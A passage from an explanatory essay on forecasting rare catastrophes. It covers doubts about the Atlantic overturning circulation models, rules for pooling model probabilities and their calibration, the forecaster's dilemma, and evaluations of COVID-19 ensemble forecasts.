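
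| Chance that the models are inadequate | Probability of catastrophe if they are | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.015% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.11% |
| 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 5% | 1.0% |

Both of the added numbers are hard to estimate. For the first, Ord and colleagues look at how often published science is wrong. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. Retractions reflect only serious errors that somebody notices, so this is a lower bound, and error rates may differ in other sciences. If specialists openly dispute whether the models contain the right mechanism, even 2% may be far too low.

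They also divide possible failures into faults of calculation, model and theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old had a fault of theory, since it left out heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. In an ensemble, separate teams may catch one another's errors in calculation, and differently built models may expose a neglected process. But even different models built by Kelvin's contemporaries could all have left out radioactivity.

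The 5% is even harder to estimate, since it is the probability of the catastrophe if the best models have failed. The natural starting point is what a forecaster would believe without them. If the geological record shows that a similar change happened in one of twenty comparable periods, 5% is a reasonable first guess. If one model includes the disputed mechanism, its result is another possible source. Experts can also supply a figure, but they may have based it on the same models, in which case it would not be independent evidence. A model that already makes extreme trends too rare also gives more cause for concern than one whose faults are unrelated to the event.

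If none of these is available, a forecaster should report a range. With a 2% chance of inadequacy, raising the second number from 0.5% to 50% raises the total from 0.02% to 1%. People who accept the same models and the same 2% could then disagree by a factor of fifty, and further study of the models' agreement would not narrow that gap.

This reasoning could make anything look dangerous unless the forecaster also has a reason to think the event would have an appreciable probability if the models were wrong. No argument is perfect, so nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, failing to drop the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. That answer works for choosing between actions but is not enough for a forecast. Marine ice cliff instability, unlike the pencil, has a proposed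 mechanism.

One test case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist who had worked on the question spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far greater. An influential paper on another danger, a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the whole planet, used about 30 steps of argument to reach a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of failing somewhere. It did contain a flaw, which physicists overlooked for the first five years that the collider ran. Yet the corrected analysis gave an even lower bound, below 10⁻¹² per year, which shows that a flaw in an argument for safety does not mean the danger is real.

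Doubt about the models moves a forecast towards what the forecaster would believe without them, so it can lower a probability as well as raise it. Suppose the models put the chance of a collapse at 99%, there is a 10% chance that they are inadequate, and without them the forecaster would say 30%. The total is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 92%. When the models give an extremely small probability, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt almost always raises the total. A probability of 3% could move either way. If some models simulate collapse too easily and the other evidence suggests only 0.5%, a 20% chance of inadequacy lowers the 3% to 2.5%.

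The best way to reduce the doubt is to find arguments that would not fail together. The later safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider uses three arguments, each needed only if the ones before it are wrong. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. Second, if they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. Third, if that reasoning also failed, dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The third argument depends more on observations of stars than on theories of black-hole decay.

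## A disputed case: collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the ocean current in many of the examples so far, shows how hard it can be to interpret agreement among real models. It carries warm, salty water north. In the far north this water loses heat to the air, becomes denser and sinks before returning south. The heat it releases makes north-western Europe milder. Oceanographers measure the flow in sverdrups (Sv), where 1 Sv is a million cubic metres per second. The salt helps make the northern water dense enough to sink. If the circulation weakens, it brings less salt north, so less water sinks and the circulation weakens further. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in a simple model that such a circulation can have two stable states and switch abruptly between them.

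People use "collapse" to mean at least three things. The flow may stop or reverse. It may fall below a threshold, such as 6 Sv or 20% of its original strength. Or it may tip, meaning that it moves into a weak state and can stay there even if the climate cools again. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, show that a circulation can pass a threshold without tipping. In one climate model with a melting Greenland ice sheet, they raised the temperature by up to 10°C, and the AMOC weakened from about 17 Sv to 6 Sv at 7°C of warming and 3 Sv at 10°C. It recovered in all their cooling experiments, which started from between 1.5 and 9°C of warming.

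Even the 3 Sv depends on where in the ocean the researchers measured the flow. For the same weakest state, their alternatives gave:

| Measure of AMOC strength | Weakest value | Below 6 Sv? |
|---|---|---|
| Flow at 26°N, at a fixed depth of 730 m | About 3 Sv | Yes |
| Highest value at 26°N, at any depth below 200 m | About 5 Sv | Yes |
| Highest value between 20°N and 50°N, at any depth below 200 m | About 6.5 Sv | No |

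The IPCC's assessments show how much can depend on trust in the models. Its earlier reports called an abrupt collapse before 2100 very unlikely (a probability below 10%) because no projection contained one. Its 2021 report expressed only medium confidence that none would occur. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) says the IPCC became more cautious because it judged that errors in the models could make their AMOC unrealistically stable.

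### Thirty-four models without a complete collapse

*Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 models from CMIP's sixth phase in an experiment that instantly quadruples carbon dioxide. After 90 years, the AMOC had weakened in every model, by 20% to 81% (54% on average), but had not stopped in any. Seven of the models also had runs that added 0.3 Sv of fresh water to the northern Atlantic, about 30 times what Greenland now contributes. In those runs the AMOC weakened by 61% on average but again did not stop.

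The researchers also explained why it persisted:

1. Strong westerly winds over the Southern Ocean draw deep water up to the surface.
2. The volume of water in the ocean stays the same, so an equal amount has to sink somewhere else, in either the Atlantic or the Indo-Pacific.
3. As long as the winds continue, the AMOC can therefore stop only if enough water sinks in the Indo-Pacific to replace it.
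4. Sinking did begin there in 91% of the models, but it was too weak to balance all the water that the winds drew up.

This makes the result more convincing than the number of models alone would. The first two steps rest on well-understood physics and would hold in the real ocean even if all 34 models simulated the North Atlantic poorly. The fourth step is weaker because it depends on how much water sinks in the Indo-Pacific, which all the models could get wrong. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that if the models underestimate the possibility of strong Pacific overturning, they may also underestimate the risk of an AMOC collapse. Some evidence suggests that the Pacific had an active overturning circulation in past climates when the AMOC was weak.

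They concluded that a collapse this century is unlikely, and *Author Correction* (2025) defines "collapse" here as a weakening to below 6 Sv. The 34 models are probably not unanimous by that definition. In at least one, the circulation lost 81% of its strength under quadrupled carbon dioxide, which would leave it below 6 Sv unless it started above about 32 Sv. The models agree that the AMOC does not stop completely, but the conclusion about 6 Sv also depends on assuming that the forcing this century will be milder than in the experiment.

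### Shutdown in every high-emission extension

Most climate projections end in 2100. Drijfhout and colleagues collected the 20 available CMIP6 simulations that continue to 2300 or 2500, which came from ten models. Nine of the models had run the high-emission scenario, and the AMOC shut down in all nine. The flow in these models fell from between 14 and 26 Sv in the late twentieth century to between 1 and 6 Sv by the end of the simulations. The researchers counted a shutdown when the flow at about 1,000 metres had fallen below 6 Sv and less than 2.5 Sv was moving north beneath the well-mixed surface layer. After a shutdown, the ocean north of 45°N released less than a fifth as much heat to the air as it does today.

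In the simulations, the collapse begins when warming stops surface water from losing enough heat to sink. Deep mixing in the northern seas ceases around the middle of this century, less salt arrives from the south, and the feedback in Stommel's model then drives the decline. The shutdown takes another 50 to 100 years, so a run that ends in 2100 may not show it.

The two studies' results are compatible, although they sound contradictory. Their conclusions differ mostly because they use different end dates and definitions of collapse. Drijfhout and colleagues point out that a remnant of the circulation survives in their simulations too, as Baker and colleagues would expect. Madge (2025), in *Climate change*, announced the first result for the Met Office under the headline "AMOC likely to withstand future warming". His opening sentence limits the claim to this century. Without that limit, the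 claim would conflict with all nine of the extended high-emission runs.

The nine models, all of which show a shutdown, are also a small sample. They are the models whose builders chose to continue the run. Even if they were independent draws from all the models that could have been extended, the 95% upper limit on the share that avoid a shutdown would be about 28%.

### What the 70%, 37% and 25% count

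Drijfhout and colleagues also estimate that the AMOC shuts down in 70% of models under high emissions, 37% under intermediate emissions and 25% under low emissions. These widely quoted figures required guessing what would have happened in models that stopped in 2100. In every extended run where the AMOC was below about 10 Sv by 2100, it later shut down, so they assumed the same would happen in the other models. Under high emissions, 57% of the models that stopped in 2100 were below that level. Adding the nine extended models, in which the AMOC always shut down, brought the share to 70%.

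These two percentages would fit 12 of the 21 unextended models and 21 of all 30. If those counts are right, more than half of the shutdowns behind the 70% are predictions about extended simulations that nobody has run. The rule may be too cautious, since the overturning in three of the extended models was still above 10 Sv in 2100 and shut down later.

The evidence is thinner for the other scenarios. Only two models, both from the same American family, had extended the intermediate scenario. In one model, the AMOC shut down in two of 14 runs with slightly different starting states and recovered in the rest. The other model showed no shutdown in five runs. In the two runs with a shutdown, the AMOC fell below 10 Sv only in the middle of the twenty-second century. The rule about 2100 therefore comes entirely from the high- and low-emission scenarios, and the 37% figure depends on the assumption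 that the rule also holds for the intermediate one. Under low emissions, two of nine extended runs ended in a shutdown.

Guo and colleagues dispute the rule. In their model, the AMOC fell below 10 Sv at 4°C of warming, but when they held the temperature roughly steady, it stayed stable for centuries and recovered slightly. They argue that the rule comes from scenarios in which warming mostly continues, so it is not evidence that a weak AMOC must shut down. But the two low-emission shutdowns occurred even though the forcing in that scenario starts to fall around 2050. The evidence against the rule also comes from just one model. Researchers could test the rule by extending the simulations of more models and by simulating cooling in those where the AMOC has become weak.

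Even with a perfect rule, these percentages would not be probabilities, because they are shares of an ensemble of opportunity and each assumes a particular emissions scenario. In climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026), the climate scientist David Armstrong McKay adds that the models lack processes that matter for tipping. He says the shares probably include steady declines as well as tipping, so they do not give the chance of crossing a point of no return. Drijfhout and colleagues list errors in both directions. Many models have a salinity error that makes the AMOC too stable, and most leave out the growing flow of meltwater from Greenland. But the models also seem too sensitive to aerosols, the small particles in polluted air, which could make the AMOC weaken too much as the air becomes cleaner. They conclude that nobody can be certain whether the models overestimate or underestimate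 the risk.

### Using observations to choose between models

If the models disagree about how much the AMOC will weaken, it seems natural to trust those that best match the real ocean. An observational constraint applies this idea. Researchers find something measurable today that is related, across the models, to the future change. They then estimate that relationship with a regression and enter the observed value to get a corrected projection.

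In an invented example, models project 5 percentage points more weakening by 2100 for every 0.1 units of extra salt in their present-day South Atlantic. The average model projects 32% weakening, but its South Atlantic is 0.3 units too fresh. The corrected projection is 32 + 3 × 5 = 47%.

In April 2026, Valentin Portmann and colleagues published a constraint that used many variables at once, including temperature and salinity across the surface of the Atlantic. With only a few dozen models and many related variables, ordinary regression can easily fit coincidences. They therefore used ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients bⱼ to minimise

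Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ bⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the weakening in model i and xᵢⱼ is the value of variable j in that model. The first term measures how badly the formula fits the models. The second penalises large coefficients, with a strength set by λ, so a variable gets a big influence only if it improves the fit substantially.

For the intermediate scenario, the method changed the projected weakening by 2100 from 32 ± 37%, a range that included a slight strengthening, to 51 ± 8%. According to BBC Science Focus' *The US coastline is heading for an ocean disaster*, many models make the South Atlantic too fresh and the North Atlantic too cold, and the method corrects for both errors. Science News' *The outlook for a climate-regulating ocean current is…not good* (2026) reports that South Atlantic salinity made the biggest difference. Models with saltier water there tend to show more weakening,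 and measurements show that the water is getting saltier.

Portmann and colleagues chose ridge regression because it did best in a leave-one-out test, which predicted the weakening in each model from the other models. Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* puts the reduction in prediction error at 79% compared with the standard approach. This is good evidence that the method can predict another climate model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about the ocean, because the relationship between salinity and weakening comes from the models, and the ±8% does not allow for an error that they share.

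Other specialists had similar doubts. Laura Jackson of the Met Office, a co-author of Baker's study, told Live Science that it was still an open question which projections were most likely. María Paz Chidichimo, an oceanographer in Buenos Aires, said that the size and timing of the decline remained uncertain because the projections vary so much. David Thornalley of University College London found the result worrying but noted the uncertainty about how well models simulate the AMOC. But Stefan Rahmstorf, a co-author of Drijfhout's study, told Science News that the work showed "very convincingly" that the simulations with the strongest decline were the most realistic.

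Caltech's *Atlantic Ocean Current Expected to Undergo Limited Weakening with Climate Change* describes a study from a year earlier in which David Bonan and colleagues used a different constraint, the present strength of the AMOC, and got nearly the opposite answer. In models with a stronger AMOC, the circulation usually reaches deeper. Warming and fresh water at the surface can then affect more of the ocean below, so the AMOC weakens more. After correcting for this with measurements of the real circulation, they projected a weakening of only 18–43% by the end of the century, even in the highest-emission scenarios.

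The ranges from the two studies meet only at 43%. Each range covers the uncertainty that remains after the researchers chose which observations to use and how to use them, but not the uncertainty about that choice. Portmann's approach uses more information, while Bonan's has a clearer physical explanation. Averaging the two results would hide the question of which present-day model errors determine the projected weakening.

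Some news reports also confused the amount of weakening with the probability of collapse. Channel 4 News, for example, reported that scientists put the chance of a catastrophic slowdown this century at over 50%. The 51% is a projected loss of strength, and the study did not calculate a probability of collapse. Rahmstorf separately judged the chance of an eventual shutdown to be more than 50%. A 51% loss would reduce an AMOC of 17 Sv to about 8.3 Sv, below Drijfhout's threshold of 10 Sv, so his judgement makes sense if that threshold is sound. But the 51% projection and the threshold both rely on CMIP models, so they do not support his judgement independently.

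### A warning sign missing from all the models

A system close to tipping often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. In a simple model, each year's deviation from normal is the previous year's deviation multiplied by a factor *a*, plus random noise. If *a* is 0.5, only 3% of a disturbance remains after five years. If *a* is 0.9, 59% remains, and the variance is about four times as large as when *a* is 0.5 because lingering disturbances add to new ones. Rising variance and a stronger correlation between consecutive years may therefore be signs that a system is losing stability.

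Earlier studies found signs of critical slowing down in sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland, which many researchers use as an indirect measure of the AMOC. Boers (*PLOS Climate*, October 2026) searched for the same signs in simulations of 1850 to 2014 by 27 CMIP models. None of the models showed critical slowing down in the temperature index. Most showed none in the simulated circulation either, although a few individual runs did.

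The observations do show the sign, so all 27 models differ from the real ocean in the same way. Their agreement may reflect a shared error, and we can't conclude from it that the AMOC is stable. Boers also concludes that the observed sign probably comes from the AMOC and could mean that the real circulation is losing stability. If something else could produce the sign, such as a change in the atmosphere, the sign should have appeared in at least some simulations, and it did not.

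This is a reasonable way to eliminate rival explanations, but it works only if the models are right about every other influence on these temperatures and wrong about the AMOC. That could be true, but the 27 models' agreement is not evidence for it. Measurement methods have also changed greatly since 1850, and a simulation that leaves out those changes cannot rule them out as a cause.

Four months before that study appeared, 61 experts from 11 countries met to discuss the AMOC. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts broadly agreed that warning signs such as critical slowing down are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. They were concerned about false alarms and thought the statistics reveal too little without a better physical understanding of the system. They disagreed deeply about how North Atlantic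 temperatures relate to the AMOC, because winds, clouds and aerosols also affect those temperatures. Boers's argument depends on that relationship. His results are a good reason to doubt the models' stability, but they do not show that a collapse is near.

The experts broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the planet warms, but they disagreed about whether it has already weakened since about 1850 and whether it can tip under realistic forcing. Most thought it plausible that the circulation has more than one stable state, but the experts disagreed about how likely human influence is to push it from one to another.

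### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The models' agreement is most useful for forecasting the direction of change. All 34 of Baker's models show weakening, though by very different amounts, and basic physics gives a reason to expect it. Their agreement also supports the claim that the AMOC will not stop completely if the southern winds persist and little water sinks in the Pacific. Neither result provides a probability that the circulation will tip.

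More simulations could resolve some of the remaining disagreement. Extending more runs past 2100 would replace the guesses behind the 70%, and simulating cooling in more models would show whether the recovery that Guo and colleagues found is typical. Researchers can also add processes that most models omit, such as the melting of Greenland's ice. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* compares four simulations that include this meltwater with four that do not, under high emissions. The meltwater reaches 0.09 Sv by 2100 and more than 0.3 Sv by 2300, but it has little effect on how abruptly the circulation weakens or whether it can recover. The circulation in Guo and colleagues' model also recovered despite continued melting. These findings make the omission of meltwater less worrying, although finer-grained models that simulate ocean eddies suggest that it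 could have a larger effect.

Other questions need measurements. Baker and colleagues call for better estimates of how much water rises in the Southern Ocean and how water circulates in the Indo-Pacific, because their argument depends on both. Continuous measurements of the AMOC began only in 2004. They show a decline of about 0.8 Sv per decade at 26°N, but the workshop participants judged the record too short to distinguish a response to warming from natural variation. Indirect evidence covers a longer period. McCarthy and Caesar (2023), in *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models*, found that observations and model ensembles often disagreed even about whether the AMOC strengthened or weakened during parts of the twentieth century. The workshop report recommends finding out whether the AMOC has weakened since the start of the industrial era, which would help test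 the models.

Deep mixing in the northern seas offers an earlier test. In many of Drijfhout's simulations it stops within the next decade or two, and measurements already show a decline over the past five to ten years, though this could be natural variation. If mixing remains strong into the 2040s, those simulations will have been wrong about the first stage of the shutdown. If it stops, that will be important evidence for them, but the later stages will remain uncertain. In Guo and colleagues' model, mixing south of Greenland also nearly ceased, but new areas of sinking appeared further north and the AMOC continued.

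## Combining models into one probability and checking it

An insurer, or a government planning sea defences, can't easily act on thirty separate simulations of the Atlantic, so somebody usually has to pool the models' probabilities, or combine them into one. Most sensible ways of pooling give similar answers for common events, but their answers for rare events can differ by a factor of five or more. There are seldom enough disasters on record to show which answer was right.

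### Three ways to pool

The linear pool is a plain or weighted average of the models' probabilities. The log-odds pool averages their log odds instead, then converts the result back into a probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Analysts can also take the median of the models' probabilities.

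Suppose three models put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%:

- **Linear pool:** (0.1% + 1% + 20%)/3 ≈ 7.0%.
- **Log-odds pool:** the log odds are −6.91, −4.60 and −1.39. Their average is −4.30, which means odds of 0.0136 and a probability of about 1.3%.
- **Median:** 1%.

Small changes to the example show how differently the rules behave:

| Models' probabilities | Linear pool | Log-odds pool | Median |
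|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 20% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 60% | 20% | 2.4% | 1% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 0% | 1% |

Adding a fourth model that gives 1% lowers the linear pool from 7.0% to 5.5%, whereas pooling the original three by log odds gives 1.3%. The choice of rule matters more here than the extra model. If the lowest estimate falls a hundredfold from 0.1%, the linear pool hardly changes, because that estimate contributed almost nothing to the total. The log-odds pool falls sharply, and a single zero forces it to zero, which is dangerous if the model gives zero only because its builders left out the mechanism that causes the event.

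The right rule depends on why the models disagree. If exactly one of the three is correct, and each is equally likely to be that one, the linear pool follows from the ordinary rules of probability. If all three are noisy estimates of the same probability, and an error that multiplies the odds by ten is as likely as one that divides them by ten, averaging the log odds makes more sense. The median protects against one bad model, but it also discards a good model if that model alone contains the right process. An analyst who picks a rule without asking where the 20% came from is still making an assumption about why the models disagree.

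### The tail of a pooled forecast

Models often give a whole probability distribution instead of a single probability. In a linear pool with weights wᵢ, the probability of exceeding a value y is

P(X > y) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(X > y)

Far out in the tail, almost all of this sum comes from whichever model has the heaviest tail. The three curves for a town's hottest day, which nearly agreed about once-a-decade heat, make a good illustration:

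| Forecast | Return period of 36°C | Return period of 40°C |
|---|---|---|
| Shape −0.4 | Infinite (impossible) | Infinite (impossible) |
| Shape −0.2 | About 450 years | Infinite (impossible) |
| Shape 0 | About 35 years | About 360 years |
| Linear pool of all three | About 96 years | About 1,080 years |

The curve with shape 0 supplies 93% of the pooled probability at 36°C and all of it at 40°C, where the pooled probability is that curve's probability divided by three. Adding seven more models that rule out 40°C would lengthen the pooled return period to about 3,600 years, but that one curve would still determine how fast the probability falls with each further degree. A probability from the extreme tail of a linear pool is therefore one model's estimate, reduced by averaging it with the others.

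*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes another way to combine the curves, called quantile averaging, which averages the values that the models assign to a given probability. The three curves put once-in-1,000-years heat at 34.0, 36.4 and 41.7°C, so their quantile average is 37.4°C. The linear pool puts it at 39.9°C. A city that designs its power grid for 1,000-year heat would plan for a temperature 2.5°C higher if it used the linear pool.

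### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too timid

The linear pool, a weighted average of the members' forecasts, is by far the most popular rule. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that averaging two or more distinct calibrated forecasts this way always gives an uncalibrated one, with probabilities too close to the middle.

An invented example shows why. Two clues help predict whether a river will flood, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. The river floods in 90% of cases when both clues are present, 50% when only one is, and 10% when neither is. One forecaster sees only the first clue and another sees only the second. Each correctly says 70% when her clue is present and 30% when it is absent, so both are calibrated.

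| Clues present | Average of the two forecasts | How often it floods |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70% | 90% |
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 30% | 10% |

When both forecasters say 70%, they have different reasons for concern, and the average leaves out the fact that there are two reasons. The general proof for two equally weighted forecasts is short. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let P be the average of the forecasts p₁ and p₂. A calibrated forecast has E[YP] = E[P²], where E means the long-run average. If p₁ and p₂ are each calibrated, then

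E[YP] − E[P²] = E[(p₁ − p₂)²]/4

If the two forecasts ever differ, the right side is positive, so the pool is underconfident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this to a broad family of scores and finds that the pool's underconfidence is proportional to the average disagreement among its members. Quantile averaging of calibrated forecasts also produces underconfident forecasts.

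An underconfident average can still be a better forecast than the individual forecasts it combines. On the Brier score, where lower is better, each flood forecaster scores 0.21 and their average scores 0.19. A forecaster who saw both clues would score 0.17.

### Extremising

The usual remedy is to extremise the pooled probability, which means pushing it towards 0 or 1. A simple method multiplies the pooled log odds by a constant a > 1. In the flood example, a = 2.6 changes 70% to 90% and 30% to 10%, the correct values. Ranjan and Gneiting instead transform the linear pool using the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, with parameters fitted to past forecasts. Setting both parameters to 5 gives the same corrections.

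Extremising helps only if the forecasters have different information. Suppose both see the same clue and correctly put the chance of a flood at 70%. Their average is also 70%, and extremising it to 90% would make a calibrated forecast overconfident. The right value of a depends on how much information the members share, which is again the problem of the effective number of models.

For rare events, extremising can move the probability in the wrong direction. Suppose a catastrophe has a base rate of 0.1%, and three models each raise it to 1% based on current conditions. Multiplying the log odds by 2.6 would reduce the pooled 1% to less than one in 100,000, although every model put the risk above the base rate. An analyst should measure how far each model moves the odds from the base rate, not from 50%. Each model has multiplied the odds by about ten, so if their evidence is independent, the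 odds should rise about a thousandfold, to a probability of 51%. If all three relied on the same evidence, the pooled probability should stay at 1%. An analyst can't tell which case applies from the forecasts alone.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that linear pooling tends to widen the spread of a forecast. The wider spread is a fault if the individual models are calibrated but a benefit if they are overconfident, as models often are. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites work by Hora in which pooling overconfident forecasts improved calibration. Extremising such a pool undoes the improvement.

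Gneiting and Ranjan note that forecasters would ideally combine their information instead of their probabilities. If the two flood forecasters told each other their clues, both would say 90% and nobody would need a pooling rule. In practice, there may be too much data to share, companies may keep theirs secret, and experts can't always say what their opinions rest on. For models, the nearest equivalent would be a single model with every group's data and mechanisms. When that isn't possible, analysts have to estimate the correction from past forecasts and their outcomes.

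### How many cases a check needs

Suppose a pooled forecast gives a catastrophe a 1% probability each year, and a critic thinks the true figure is 2%. The number of independent cases needed to tell them apart is approximately

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is 0.01 and p₁ is 0.02. By the usual standards, the test should have at most a 5% chance of rejecting the 1% probability if it is correct (z₁ = 1.645) and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the true probability is 2% (z₂ = 0.842). This requires about 800 cases, with 8 events expected at 1% and 16 at 2%. At one case a year, the test would take about 800 years. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% would require about 8,000 cases.

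The cases also have to be independent. Fifty neighbouring towns hit by the same heatwave are closer to one case than to fifty. Forecasters can collect cases faster by pooling different kinds of event, such as floods, bank failures and (in principle) leaps in AI progress. But pooling measures their general skill at 1% forecasts, and a forecaster who is well calibrated over 800 assorted events can still be badly wrong about a particular subject, such as ocean currents.

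### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards people who always predict disaster. Judging them this way is tempting because disasters are so scarce.

In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know and a larger part that nobody can predict. The "perfect" forecaster uses all the knowable information. The "unconditional" forecaster always predicts the long-run average, which is zero. The "extremist" takes the perfect forecast and adds 2.5 every time. The table gives their average errors:

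| Forecaster | Error over all cases | Error over the largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist, a forecaster who always exaggerates, has by far the largest error overall but the smallest in the extreme cases. Outcomes are usually extreme because their unpredictable part happened to be large, so even the best possible forecast is too low in those cases, and the extremist's is closer by luck. When most of the outcome is predictable, the best possible forecast is the most accurate in extreme cases too, but few rare catastrophes are that predictable.

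The problem has consequences outside simulations. After the 2008 financial crisis, commentators attributed superior foresight to the economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter because they had not warned the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if people examine forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters have an incentive to predict disasters because they face no penalty for false alarms.

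One solution is to group cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. This is an ordinary calibration test. A second is to use a score that concentrates on the tail but still counts every case. Lerch and colleagues recommend scores such as

∫ᵣ^∞ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

where r is the threshold for an extreme, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if the actual outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. An extremist who gives high values too much probability now loses points every time nothing extreme happens. With the threshold set at the top 5%, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

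This removes the reward for exaggerating the risk of extreme events, but data are still scarce, as the tiny gap between 0.018 and 0.019 suggests. In most of Lerch and colleagues' experiments, statistical tests that used tail-weighted scores were no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests that used ordinary scores.

### A pooled forecast with millions of checks

Epidemics are among the few cases where researchers have done large-scale checks of pooled forecasts of sudden change. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week, dozens of teams submitted forecasts of cases and deaths for the coming weeks, and the hub combined them into an ensemble.

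*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks and 55 locations. Individual models varied greatly in accuracy, and the ensemble beat every model that contributed to it.

Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, partly because reported cases help predict later deaths, while no equally reliable signal precedes cases. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. The ensemble was again among the most accurate. Only one entrant did better on most measures, and its submissions ended in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Most state-level models did worse than a baseline that assumed the next month would look like the last week.

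The ensemble's intervals failed during surges, when people most needed them. As cases began to surge in November 2020, its 95% intervals for the states contained fewer than half of the outcomes, even for forecasts one week ahead. Similar failures followed in the Delta and Omicron waves. In December 2021 the CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts. In the last set it posted, the outcome fell outside the 95% interval in most locations at every forecast length.

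The models made the same kind of mistake at the same time, so combining their forecasts could not cancel it. Teams generally predicted too few cases while numbers were rising and too many while they were falling, and only three of the 26 models included changes in people's behaviour during the forecast period. Weighting the models by past performance did not produce better forecasts than the simple ensemble. The baseline outperformed most teams during rapid rises and falls because its intervals were wider, not because it predicted those changes.

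The pooling rule may also have mattered. The hub took the median of the teams' values at each quantile. If 19 of 20 models predict a quiet month and one predicts a surge, the median barely changes. A linear pool gives the lone model 5% of the probability, which raises the upper end of the 95% interval to the middle of that model's forecast. But this also makes the interval much wider when the lone model is wrong. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports a case from Victoria in March 2022, when a single very uncertain model made the whole ensemble's interval extremely broad.

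Later evaluations show milder versions of the same pattern. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the US influenza ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead in the first season, and 86% and 78% in the second. The intervals did worse when admissions changed quickly. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, published in 2026, 90% intervals often contained close to 90% of outcomes, but the share dropped for influenza in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

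Better methods have improved average accuracy. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) found that learning the weights from the previous six weeks improved the best national influenza ensemble's score by 9% in the 2023–24 season. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an AI-generated model with an average error score of 26 for COVID-19 hospitalisations in 2024–25, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble. That comparison was retrospective, and an average over a whole season does not show how well a model would forecast another surge like Omicron.

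The 9.7 million forecasts covered only three major waves, and forecasts for thousands of counties in the same wave are not thousands of independent tests. They are good evidence that the intervals were too narrow during surges, but they can't show whether the next surge has a 1% or a 2% chance of exceeding a given size.

### Ranges at stated levels of confidence

If nobody can check a pooled probability of 1%, it may be better not to combine the models' forecasts into one number. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) develops an alternative for insurers who use hurricane models.

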